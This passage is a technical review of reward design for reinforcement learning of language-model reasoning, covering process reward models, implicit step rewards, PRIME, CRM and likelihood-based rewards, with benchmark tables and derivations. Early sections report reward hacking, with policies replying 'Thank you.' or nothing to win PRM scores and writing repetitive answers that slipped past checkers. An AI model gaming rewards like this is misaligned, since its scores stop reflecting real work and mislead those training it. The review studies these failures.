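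Training worked with the minimum. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. In the last column, the policy got PRM scores on all the problems and an outcome reward on a random tenth of them.

| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward only | PRM only | PRM plus some outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
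| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone roughly matched outcome rewards, and the runs that used it needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. Adding a few outcome rewards helped all three models. The largest gain, 5.0 points over outcome rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is fragile because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a contest set of only 40 questions. The gains of 3.8 and 2.7 points on the other two models are spread over more benchmarks. All scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes runs that later went wrong look better than they were.

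Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every PRM-only experiment. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM's score rose sharply at training step 270 while the number of correct answers fell. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. This PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it gave these replies high scores. Cheng and colleagues consider hacking inevitable with this kind of PRM, and taking the minimum only delayed it.

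The baseline caused another failure. When the researchers compared each step with the average step score of the other chains, this penalized longer chains more, and the policy learned to put its entire response into one step. They fixed this by calculating the baseline per token.

Outcome rewards did not prevent every failure either. In a run that doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the policy began writing long, repetitive responses that still ended in the correct answer. The answer checker accepted them, the PRM did not penalize them, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses a reward of 0 helped little, because the policy found forms of repetition that the detector missed.

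### Step rewards learned from outcome labels

PURE still needs a PRM trained on labelled steps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found a way to get step scores from labels for whole chains. They start with two copies of a language model, freeze one as the reference and train the other. A chain's score is

chain score = β × ln( p_trained(chain) / p_reference(chain) )

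where β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. Training raises this score for chains with a correct final answer and lowers it for the rest. The score is a sum over the chain's tokens, and each step's part of the sum serves as its reward. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM. If the trained model finds a step three times as probable as the reference does, the step's reward is 0.05 × ln 3, or about 0.055. If it finds the step half as probable, the reward is about −0.035.

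Yuan and colleagues prove that the score of a prefix is a kind of average of the scores of the chains that could follow it:

prefix score = β × ln( average of exp(chain score / β), over continuations sampled from the reference model )

In the proof, the term inside the average, exp(chain score / β), is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole chain, which equals the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the continuation. The continuation's ratio averages to 1 because the trained model's probabilities for all continuations sum to 1, so only the prefix's ratio remains. This average lies between the ordinary mean, which it approaches as β grows, and the maximum, which it approaches as β shrinks. Math-Shepherd's soft labels correspond to the mean and its hard labels to the maximum.

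The identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, so it guarantees only that prefix scores agree with the model's own chain scores. Those chain scores may still be inaccurate, and the reward may still fall on a step that didn't matter.

Yuan and colleagues estimate that labelling steps by repeated completion takes 38.8 times as much computing as training a model on outcomes. Their PRMs were better at choosing among sampled solutions than a PRM built with the Math-Shepherd method. Adding step labels brought no further improvement.

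Papers describe both the implicit PRM's reward and answer likelihood in terms of log-likelihood, but the two measure different things. For a single step, the implicit PRM gives

implicit PRM reward = β × [ ln p_trained(step given prefix) − ln p_reference(step given prefix) ]

The implicit PRM compares two models' probabilities for the same reasoning text, whereas the step gain compares one model's probabilities for the reference answer before and after the step. For the step that notices six numbers were counted twice, the implicit PRM measures how much training on outcomes raised the probability of that sentence, and the step gain measures how much adding the sentence raises the probability of the answer, 47. The implicit PRM also needs only a verdict on each chain, which can come from running a program's tests, rather than a written answer.

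### PRIME: updating the PRM along with the policy

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, uses the implicit PRM in reinforcement learning. The policy, the PRM and the reference all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, so the PRM at first gives every token a reward of zero. In each round, the policy writes four responses to each of 256 problems, and a program checks whether each response is correct. The trainer discards problems that are too easy or too hard, updates the PRM on the remaining results, and then updates the policy. Each token's advantage is the sum of two parts, one from the outcome reward and one from the PRM's rewards for that token and all later ones. Both parts use a leave-one-out baseline, the average over the other responses to the same problem, as in the policy gradient method RLOO.

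The comparison with outcome rewards started from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. After 240 steps, the average was 36.9% with outcome rewards alone and 41.0% with PRIME. PRIME reached the outcome-only run's reward on the training problems in 40% as many steps. Each step took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), so PRIME reached that reward in about half the time. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the mathematics tests, both runs scored 20.0%. In a longer experiment of 800 steps, PRIME kept a lead of 3.7%.

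The size of the gain depended on the algorithm. PRIME added 4.1 points to RLOO and 3.6 to PPO, but only 1.8 to REINFORCE and 1.7 to GRPO. With GRPO, scores fell on two of the seven benchmarks.

Updating the PRM during training was very important. Cui and colleagues also trained a PRM in advance on 500,000 extra examples. When they froze it, its accuracy at telling correct chains from incorrect ones started high but fell as the policy's responses became less like the text the PRM had learned from. PRMs that they updated during training grew more accurate. The best results came from the PRM with no advance training, perhaps because it learned only from the current policy's responses.

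PRIME was also much faster than VinePPO, which estimates the value of each reasoning step by sampling continuations. VinePPO took 13.94 hours for 96 training steps with a small model and reached 18.4% on MATH problems, while PRIME took 1.22 hours and reached 18.8%.

It is less clear that PRIME's gains come from giving different steps different credit. Without discounting, the rewards from token t onwards add up to

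score of the whole chain − score of the prefix before token t

The prefix score does not depend on what the policy writes next, so it acts as a baseline that can reduce noise but leaves the average gradient unchanged. The PRM therefore changes the average direction of training only through its score for the whole chain, which is the same for every token. The same holds for answer likelihood whenever a trainer credits each token with all later step gains.

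An experiment by Cui and colleagues separates the effects of the prefix score and the whole-chain score. REINFORCE with outcome rewards alone gave an average score of 36.0%. Subtracting the prefix score as a baseline gave 36.6%, and using the full PRM reward, which adds the whole-chain score, gave 37.8%. Most of this small gain therefore came from grading whole chains, though differences of about a point could easily be chance.

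Cui and colleagues also describe their reward as potential-based shaping, which assigns each state a value and rewards changes in that value. Such shaping speeds up learning, but it preserves the best policy only if every finished chain has the same value. In PRIME, that value is a learned score that varies between chains, so a policy could gain by exploiting errors in the score. Updating the PRM reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

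*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the implicit PRM to agents that act over many turns and trains it on pairs of attempts at the same task. The paper describes PRIME as suitable only for outcomes that are either right or wrong, although Cui and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the outcome for programming problems.

### Tying step scores to the final answer

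Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, return to labelled steps but give the scores a stricter meaning. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), trains a model to predict h(t), the probability that step t is the first to put the correct answer out of reach, given that no earlier step did. The chance that a chain is still sound after step t is the product of the terms 1 − h for all steps so far. The reward for a step is

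reward of step t = ln(1 − h(t))

and the rewards add up to the logarithm of the predicted chance that the whole chain is correct. If h is 0.01, 0.05 and 0.60 for three steps, the rewards are −0.01, −0.05 and −0.92, and the chain has a predicted 38% chance of being correct. No reward can exceed zero, so padding a chain with harmless steps earns nothing.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from their scores.

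| Reward | Without outcome rewards | With outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | | 43.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| PRIME | | 44.5 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |

With the ordinary PRM, the reward climbed quickly as the policy's responses filled with repetition and accuracy fell. Training with CRM stayed stable and scored higher than training with outcome rewards, although it used none during reinforcement learning. CRM did rely on reference answers before that, because its step labels came from the Math-Shepherd dataset. Its average also depends heavily on AIME 2024, a test of 30 questions on which CRM scored 43.3% alone but 33.3% with outcome rewards added. Without that test, CRM with outcome rewards would have a higher average than CRM alone. PRIME beat outcome rewards by less than one point here, a much smaller margin than in Cui and colleagues' own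 comparison.

Other work suggests that whether a PRM helps depends on its quality. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained PRMs without reference answers and used them as rewards. The policy averaged 41.1% on three mathematics benchmarks when the PRM wrote out its checking before judging each step, and 34.0% when the PRM judged steps directly, compared with 38% for outcome rewards based on reference answers. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge PRMs by how well policies learn from them. It trains its PRM partly by contrasting steps with one another, because precise labels for individual steps are hard to obtain.

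These results are evidence against treating DeepSeek's verdict as a general rule, but most come from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Cui and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion, and none of the experiments repeats DeepSeek's attempt at its scale.

### Whether outcomes alone need more data

Faster training with step rewards could mean that outcomes carry too little information, or only that current algorithms use it badly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie address this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They consider a fixed dataset of n chains, each with H steps and one total reward. The learner picks, from a set R of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. Their theorem bounds the error that results when this learned function evaluates any policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

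error in the policy's average reward ≤ H^(3/2) × √( C × ln(|R|/δ) / n )

Here |R| is the number of candidates, and C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often the policy visits a pair and how often the dataset contains it. A learner can therefore fill in the missing step rewards and pass the data to any algorithm that expects them. This requires more data than having true step rewards, by at most a polynomial factor in H.

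Earlier analyses measured coverage over whole chains, which can be exponentially worse. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices each, and the state at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. If the dataset's choices are random and the policy always picks the first option, C is 2, but the ratio for the whole chain is 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie avoid the larger number because many chains pass through the same states. Errors in the early and late parts of a chain can cancel in its total, but this cancellation can't persist when different beginnings and endings meet at a common state.

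Language models rarely satisfy this condition. Their state is the whole text so far, so two chains that differ in one early token never share a state again. The paper acknowledges that coverage of states then essentially becomes coverage of whole chains. Outcome and step rewards still have similar guarantees, but both can require an impractical amount of data.

The theorem also assumes that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the dataset was collected in advance. The paper leaves data gathered during training, as in PURE and PRIME, to future work. Even when the assumptions hold, the polynomial factor can be large. The error bound grows with H^(3/2), where H is the number of steps, so keeping it constant requires data in proportion to H³, which is 8,000 for 20 steps. The theorem is about the number of examples and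 doesn't limit how many updates or hours a policy gradient method needs, so it is compatible with PRIME's twofold speedup.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that rewarding each step by its advantage, the change it makes to some policy's expected success, leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever policy supplies the estimates. They also prove that rewarding each step by the level of expected success can lead to a policy that is worse by at least a third of the maximum reward, because adding up the levels counts the same expected success again at every step. Math-Shepherd's labels measure this level. The step gain measures a change, as an advantage does, but in the probability of answering correctly immediately, so the guarantee for advantages does not extend to it.

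## One likelihood reward for the whole chain: Meta's 2026 comparison

Dividing answer likelihood among the steps of a chain makes sense only if that likelihood works as a reward at all. The simplest test is to let the policy finish its reasoning, reward the whole chain once by the probability of the reference answer given that reasoning, and compare the result with training on an ordinary outcome reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, mainly at Meta, ran this test in February 2026 with five versions of the reward, most of them from earlier papers.

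### Five ways to turn a probability into a reward

In all five versions, the trainer replaces the policy's own answer with the reference answer and computes the policy's probability for each reference token. The versions differ in how they combine these probabilities. Suppose the policy has finished a chain on the problem whose answer is 47, and gives "4" a probability of 0.5 and then "7" a probability of 0.8.

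| Reward | Formula for an answer of n tokens | Value for 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ | −0.92 |
| Average log-probability | (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n | −0.46 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | p₁ × … × pₙ | 0.40 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.65 |
| Group reward (JEPO) | ln of the answer's mean probability over all chains in the group | depends on the other chains |

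The plain probability is the likelihood reward closest to an outcome reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it as VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.40 after some chain, an outcome reward is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.40 every time. The average is the same, and Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's gradient estimate is never noisier than the outcome reward's, because it doesn't depend on which answer is sampled.

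That equivalence assumes that the correct answer can be written in only one way. If the reference answer is "8/5" and the policy tends to output "1.6", a good checker will accept it, but the VeriFree reward will be low. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic answer checking, concludes that VeriFree replaces the false positives of model-based checkers with the false negatives of exact matching. Zhou and colleagues found that adding equivalent answers to the training data helped only slightly.

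*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later showed that a likelihood reward can also be noisier than sampling and checking answers when there are many correct answers. Suppose a question has N correct answer strings with a total probability of p. A trainer could estimate p by picking one of these strings at random and multiplying its likelihood by N. In the worst case, this estimate has a variance of (N − 1)p², compared with p(1 − p) for sampling an answer and checking it. With ten correct strings and p = 0.5, the variances are 2.25 and 0.25.

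*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities because a product depends too much on its smallest factor. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.537 to 0.550. A single unexpected synonym in a long answer can therefore make the product very small. When the researchers replaced the average with the likelihood of the whole answer, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science questions that require theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%.

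RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The reward thus measures how much the whole chain improved the answer's score, much as the step gain does for one step. But the subtracted score is the same for every chain on a question, so it cancels out when the trainer compares those chains, except where a negative result was set to zero. Without the subtraction, RLPR scored 2.7 points lower on TheoremQA. The difference presumably comes from those zeros or their effect on which questions the trainer kept.

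*NOVER* (2025), which Kwiatkowski and colleagues discuss but did not test, omits the subtraction for this reason. It scores each chain by the perplexity of the reference answer, with an adjustment for the number of reasoning tokens L:

adjusted perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / (n × (1 + ln L)) )

If two chains make the answer equally likely, the longer one gets a lower score, which is better. NOVER then rewards chains by rank, regardless of how far apart their scores are. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, only the best chain in the group gets this reward. Chains that are both shorter and better than others in their group get a further reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.3% on seven text tasks, compared with 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning (training the model to reproduce given answers).

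JEPO was introduced in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A policy's overall chance of giving the reference answer is the answer's probability averaged over all the chains the policy might write. Tang and colleagues want to raise the logarithm of that average. The log-probability reward instead raises the average of the logarithms, which is never higher than the logarithm of the average and gives bad chains much more weight. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 after one chain and 0.01 after each of three others. The logarithm of the average probability is −1.46, but the average of the logarithms is −3.48.

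JEPO credits each chain with the group reward minus the group reward computed without that chain. In this example, the good chain gets +3.15 and each bad one gets −0.28. The log-probability reward, with the average of the other chains as a baseline, would give them +4.50 and −1.50. JEPO therefore penalises a bad chain only mildly when another chain in the group does well.

### Training the reasoning and the answer at once

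An outcome reward comes from a checker outside the policy, whereas a likelihood reward depends on the policy's own parameters. Training can therefore raise it by making better chains more common, or by making the reference answer more probable after the chains that the policy already writes. The gradient has one term for each:

gradient = average over chains of [ reward × gradient of ln p(chain) + gradient of the reward ]

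The gradient has two terms by the product rule, because both a chain's probability and its reward depend on the parameters. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. With the log-probability reward, the second term is the gradient of ln p(answer given chain), the same kind of gradient used in supervised fine-tuning to train a model on a given text. With the probability reward, the second term is that gradient multiplied by the answer's probability.

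That multiplier matters most when the reasoning is wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a chain that concludes there are 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. The log-probability reward trains the policy at full weight to write "6" after reasoning that leads to 7. The probability reward barely trains it to do this, because "6" is improbable after such a chain. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training at full weight encourages answers that don't match the reasoning, but they did not test this separately.

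Tang and colleagues varied the weight of the supervised term. On short mathematical answers, weights between 0 and 0.01 worked best. They suggest that a larger weight leads the policy to memorise the training answers regardless of what the chain contains. On long answers, they needed a weight of about 1. Some methods, such as RLPR, have no supervised term. RLPR treats its score as a fixed number and applies it to the response the policy wrote, so the policy never trains directly on the reference answer.

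### Design of the comparison

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, on four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, contain mathematics problems with short answers. Alpaca pairs general instructions with responses, and NuminaProof pairs theorems with proofs. These two have about 50,000 training examples each, and mostly long answers that no simple program can check.

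On the short-answer datasets, the policy generated 32 chains per question, and the researchers averaged the results of two training runs. They repeated these experiments with four chains per question, adding JEPO, which they had left out of the 32-chain runs because it is hard to run efficiently with large groups. On the long-answer datasets, they used four chains per question. Except in JEPO, each chain's baseline was the average reward of the other chains in its group.

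They compared the likelihood rewards with supervised fine-tuning on the answers without reasoning. On the short-answer datasets, they also tested an outcome reward that gave 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for a response without a readable answer. In both training and testing, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

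The researchers measured accuracy under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, and under sampling at temperature 1, where it draws each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. They also measured the perplexity of the reference answer, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability.

### Equal when greedy, worse when sampling

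The table gives the results with 32 chains per question. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model and dataset | Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Outcome | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| | Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| | Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen, MATH | Outcome | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.3 |
| | Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.6 |
| | Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.9 |
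| Llama, DeepScaleR | Outcome | 28.6 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| | Log-probability | 32.4 | 18.0 | 2.3 |
| | Probability | 31.8 | 28.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Outcome | 38.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| | Log-probability | 37.9 | 25.8 | 1.8 |
| | Probability | 38.7 | 36.8 | 15.3 |

Under greedy decoding, the log-probability reward did about as well as the outcome reward. At this group size, both log-probability variants scored slightly below the outcome reward on DeepScaleR with Qwen, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood variant beat it. The outcome reward's results there have an uncertainty of 2.4 points. With four chains per question, the log-probability reward fell behind the outcome reward in three of the four settings, by 1.5 to 1.7 points. The log-probability reward has a clear advantage in the table only on DeepScaleR with Llama. With either 32 or four chains, averaging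 the log-probability over the answer's tokens changed greedy accuracy by less than a point, except for Qwen on MATH with four chains, where it added 2.2 points.

The models learned something from all these rewards that they did not learn from supervised fine-tuning. Llama answered 17.1% of the MATH problems correctly under greedy decoding before training, and 14.4% after fine-tuning on answers alone. Part of the rise to 43% may come from learning to write answers in the expected form, since only exact matches counted, but the models fine-tuned on answers alone could have learned this too.

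With sampling, the ranking changed. The log-probability reward trailed the outcome reward by 7 to 13 points, while the probability reward stayed within about two points of the outcome reward. The log-probability reward gave far lower perplexity, whereas training Qwen on DeepScaleR with the outcome reward raised perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9.

One policy can be better than another by one measure and worse by a different one. For example, suppose two policies each answer the same two questions.

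| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer, question 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the correct answer, question 2 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Average probability | 0.505 | 0.40 |
| Average logarithm | −2.30 | −0.92 |
| Perplexity | 10 | 2.5 |

Training on the probability favours policy A, and training on its logarithm favours policy B. Sampled accuracy is the average probability, so A gets 50.5% and B gets 40%. Under greedy decoding, A gets the first question right and almost certainly misses the second. B gets both right if no wrong answer has a probability above 0.4, for instance because the remaining 0.6 is spread over several wrong answers. So B can do better than A under greedy decoding and in perplexity, but worse under sampling.

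Rewarding the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself also changes which questions the policy learns from, because the logarithm measures ratios. With the plain probability, the reward rises little when the policy becomes more likely to give a correct answer it almost never gives, and falls little when the policy becomes certain of a wrong one. The logarithmic reward falls sharply in the second case, so the policy learns to leave some probability on every plausible alternative, and sampling sometimes picks one of them.

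Kwiatkowski and colleagues computed perplexity from a single chain per question, which penalizes policies whose chains vary in quality. For Llama on MATH, they also averaged the answer's probability over 32 chains before taking the logarithm. This raised the average log-probability per token from −1.97 to −1.32 with the probability reward and from −0.79 to −0.68 with the log-probability reward. Supervised fine-tuning scored −0.97, so the order of the three methods stayed the same.

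Tang and colleagues found the plain log-probability reward weaker than JEPO on MATH. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute that result to sampling at temperature 1 and consider JEPO's extra complexity unjustified. But in their own results with four chains per question, JEPO beat the log-probability reward in three of the four settings under greedy decoding, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Under sampling, it led in all four by 3.5 to 6.2 points, although it still trailed the outcome reward.

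### Disagreement with earlier results

Other researchers have reported larger differences between the likelihood rewards. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from many fields other than mathematics and tested it on seven benchmarks, sampling at temperature 1. RLPR averaged 53.6%, a rule-based outcome reward 52.6% and VeriFree 49.4%. Under sampling in the Meta comparison, the plain probability beat the average token probability by 3 to 8 points in every setting.

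Several differences could explain this. VeriFree's training data contains only answers of fewer than seven tokens, while Yu and colleagues also used longer ones, for which a product of probabilities becomes very small. The version of RLPR in the Meta comparison also omits the subtraction and doesn't remove questions on which all chains score alike. Kwiatkowski and colleagues graded answers by exact match, while Yu and colleagues used language models to grade answers that rules handle badly. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the same likelihood method gets different scores in papers with different graders.

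Likelihood rewards can help most where rules cannot recognise a correct answer. Yu and colleagues had people judge sampled responses to 50 general questions and 50 mathematical ones, then measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. On the general questions, *Checking the Checkers* reports about 0.90 for the average token probability, compared with 0.69 for a model trained to check answers and 0.61 for rules, where chance is 0.5. On the mathematical questions, the trained checker reached 0.92 and the rules 0.95, which left little room for improvement.

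Zhou and colleagues also compared VeriFree with a trained checker. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subject areas, their 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the checker. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods were nearly equal, at 46.9% and 47.0%. As the larger model trained, its accuracy on the test and the average probability of the reference answer rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. This supports using the likelihood to measure overall progress, but it doesn't show that the likelihood can identify the better of two chains, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

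### Long answers and the end of reasoning

The plain probability cannot work as a reward for long answers. The untrained Llama model gives the reference proofs in NuminaProof an average log-probability of −1.29 per token. At that rate, a proof of 300 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸, so every chain gets a reward of practically zero. After training with the probability reward, the perplexity of the proofs was still 3.62, and the average chain length had hardly changed, from 474 tokens to 470.

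With the log-probability reward, perplexity improved, but the reasoning disappeared.

| Model and dataset | Perplexity before training | After log-probability reward | After supervised fine-tuning | Chain length before training (tokens) | After log-probability reward (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 | 9 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 | 5 |
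| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 | 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 | 17 |

The lengths include formatting tokens, so a chain with no reasoning still has a length of 5. Once the policy stops reasoning, the first term of the gradient has almost nothing to train, and the second is supervised fine-tuning. The matching perplexities are therefore weak evidence for the reward. The average log-probability, the average token probability and JEPO led to the same collapse, although JEPO kept 34 tokens with Llama on NuminaProof. Perplexity was also the main measure of quality on these datasets, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the models wrote valid proofs or useful responses.

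Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely trigger. Before training, the models gave the reference answer a higher probability directly after the question than after a chain they had generated. The researchers then sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems. Among chains for the same question, longer ones tended to give the answer a lower log-probability, on both NuminaProof and MATH. The trainer compares only chains for the same question, so it initially rewards shorter ones. Pooling all the questions hides this effect on NuminaProof, where the correlation between length and log-probability becomes slightly positive.

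On MATH, chains also became shorter early in training with the log-probability reward, but they recovered. Llama's chains started at 327 tokens and ended at 299. With the probability reward, chains did not shorten in this way, and the correlation within questions was slightly positive. Yu and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between chain length and average token probability on their data, with an average rank correlation of −0.06.

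Reasoning can also collapse under other rewards. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that chains shrank towards zero length after about 70 training steps on tasks where models had to choose a label for a subjective question. Guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward as reasoning first. Forcing the models to reason lowered performance on most of these tasks, so shortening the chain was often the right way to maximize the reward.

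### Attempts to keep the reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies on the long-answer datasets. The first was a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. The second was a penalty for every token by which a chain fell short of a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens. They chose the size of this penalty to cancel the reward the policy had gained by shortening its chains. Both penalties preserved the reasoning, but the reference answers became less probable than without them.

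For the third remedy, they first trained the model to get used to reasoning before a long answer. They generated chains with the original model, placed each between its question and the reference answer, and trained the model to predict only the answer. They then started reinforcement learning from this model. Chains settled at around 100 to 200 tokens instead of vanishing, but perplexity only came close to that of supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the models' inexperience with reasoning before long answers caused some of the collapse, but that correcting this inexperience did not make the reasoning useful.

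The researchers offer two explanations and find neither complete. One is that long chains may take longer to improve, because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens mattered. Short chains would then have an early advantage that disappears with more training, as it seems to on MATH. But this doesn't explain why the probability reward caused no dip on MATH, and if it were the full explanation, the length penalty should have helped.

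The other explanation is that the model can reason internally while it writes a long answer, but must reason beforehand when the answer is a single number. A related reason may be that a written proof contains its own reasoning. When the trainer scores the reference proof, the model has all the earlier lines available as it predicts each token, so a separate chain may add little. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest testing their explanation with datasets whose answers range from short to long.

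### Longer training with JEPO

Tang and colleagues did get better results on long proofs with JEPO than with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same NuminaMath collection. At both sizes, JEPO gave unseen proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data, and its final likelihood was also higher. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that these runs lasted about ten times as long as their own and used larger batches and a lower learning rate. The models were also larger, so it remains unclear which of these differences mattered.

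Even there, much of the improvement came from the supervised term. When Tang and colleagues reduced its weight to 0.01, the 70-billion-parameter model made far less progress, and when they removed it, progress stopped at a worse level. They suggest that a chain before a proof is usually only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write out the proof itself. They did not grade the models' proofs, because even the strongest models of the time judged proofs unreliably.

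They also tested the likelihood as a fallback, on a mathematics dataset where a program could not check at least 40% of the answers. They trained on the outcome reward if any chain for a question earned a positive one, and used JEPO if none did. This lets the policy learn even from a group in which every attempt fails. The combined method learned about as fast as the outcome reward alone, measured by the program's count of correct answers. When a language model also judged the answers that the program had rejected, both the combined method and JEPO alone finished slightly ahead of the outcome reward.

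Very long reasoning may cause a different problem for these rewards. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, report that as chains grow longer, the probability of the reference answer often settles into a narrow range. The chains in a group then get almost the same reward, and GRPO training becomes unstable and inefficient. A version of the reward that accounts for this beat the best earlier checker-free method on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4.0%.

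## A reward for every step that raises the answer's probability: PACR

A single likelihood reward still gives every token in a chain the same credit. PACR (Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward) assigns credit to individual steps. Yoon and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 as an addition to the outcome reward. Its premise is that a sound step should usually make the correct answer more probable, so the answer's likelihood should tend to rise as a good chain progresses.

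PACR ends a step at each line break or sentence end, so most steps are single sentences. For each step, it measures the step gain, which is the change in the logarithm of the answer likelihood. The reward has two versions, which use these gains differently.

### Counting the gains or adding them up

Sparse-PACR counts how many steps helped:

sparse score = steps with a positive gain / all steps

chain reward = 0.9 × outcome reward + 0.1 × sparse score

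In the problem of counting the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 100, the four-step chain that reaches 47 has three positive gains, so its reward is 0.9 + 0.075 = 0.975. A correct chain always gets at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so the sparse score never puts a wrong chain ahead of a correct one. The sparse score matters most when all the chains in a group succeed or all fail, because their outcome rewards are then equal and cancel.

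PACR builds on Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, so its trainer subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* to remove two biases. GRPO divides each chain's contribution by its length, which penalises each token of a wrong chain less if the chain is long. It also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that nearly all chains get right or nearly all get wrong. Without the division by the standard deviation, small differences in reward stay small. For example, if two failed chains have sparse scores of 0.4 and 0.6, their rewards differ by only 0.02.

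The sparse score does not depend on the size of a gain. The step that identifies the double counting, with a gain of 2.30, counts the same as a remark with a gain of 0.01. A policy could therefore raise its score by splitting one useful sentence into several that each help a little.

Dense-PACR uses the size of the gains and gives each step its own credit. It first adds up the gains from a step onwards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later gains count for less:

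return from step k = gainₖ + γ × gainₖ₊₁ + γ² × gainₖ₊₂ + …

The trainer then compares this return with the returns from the same step number in the other chains, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

step score = (return − lowest return in the group) / (highest return − lowest return)

advantage of the step's tokens = 0.9 × (outcome reward − group mean) + 0.1 × step score

If a chain has already ended, its return for the missing step counts as 0. The paper gives no value for γ.

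Suppose three chains open with the same two steps, the first of which raises the likelihood of 47 from 0.02 to 0.05 and the second of which lowers it to 0.04. The first chain continues as before and reaches 47. The second stops at 53, which lowers the likelihood of 47 to 0.005. In the third, a step identifies the double counting, which raises the likelihood to 0.30, but the chain then subtracts 5 instead of 6 and ends at 48, which lowers the likelihood of 47 to 0.03. The returns for γ = 1 are as follows, with the step scores in brackets.

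| Return from | Chain ending at 47 | Chain ending at 53 | Chain ending at 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3.81 (1) | −1.39 (0) | 0.41 (0.35) |
| Step 2 | 2.89 (1) | −2.30 (0) | −0.51 (0.35) |
| Step 3 | 3.11 (1) | −2.08 (0) | −0.29 (0.35) |
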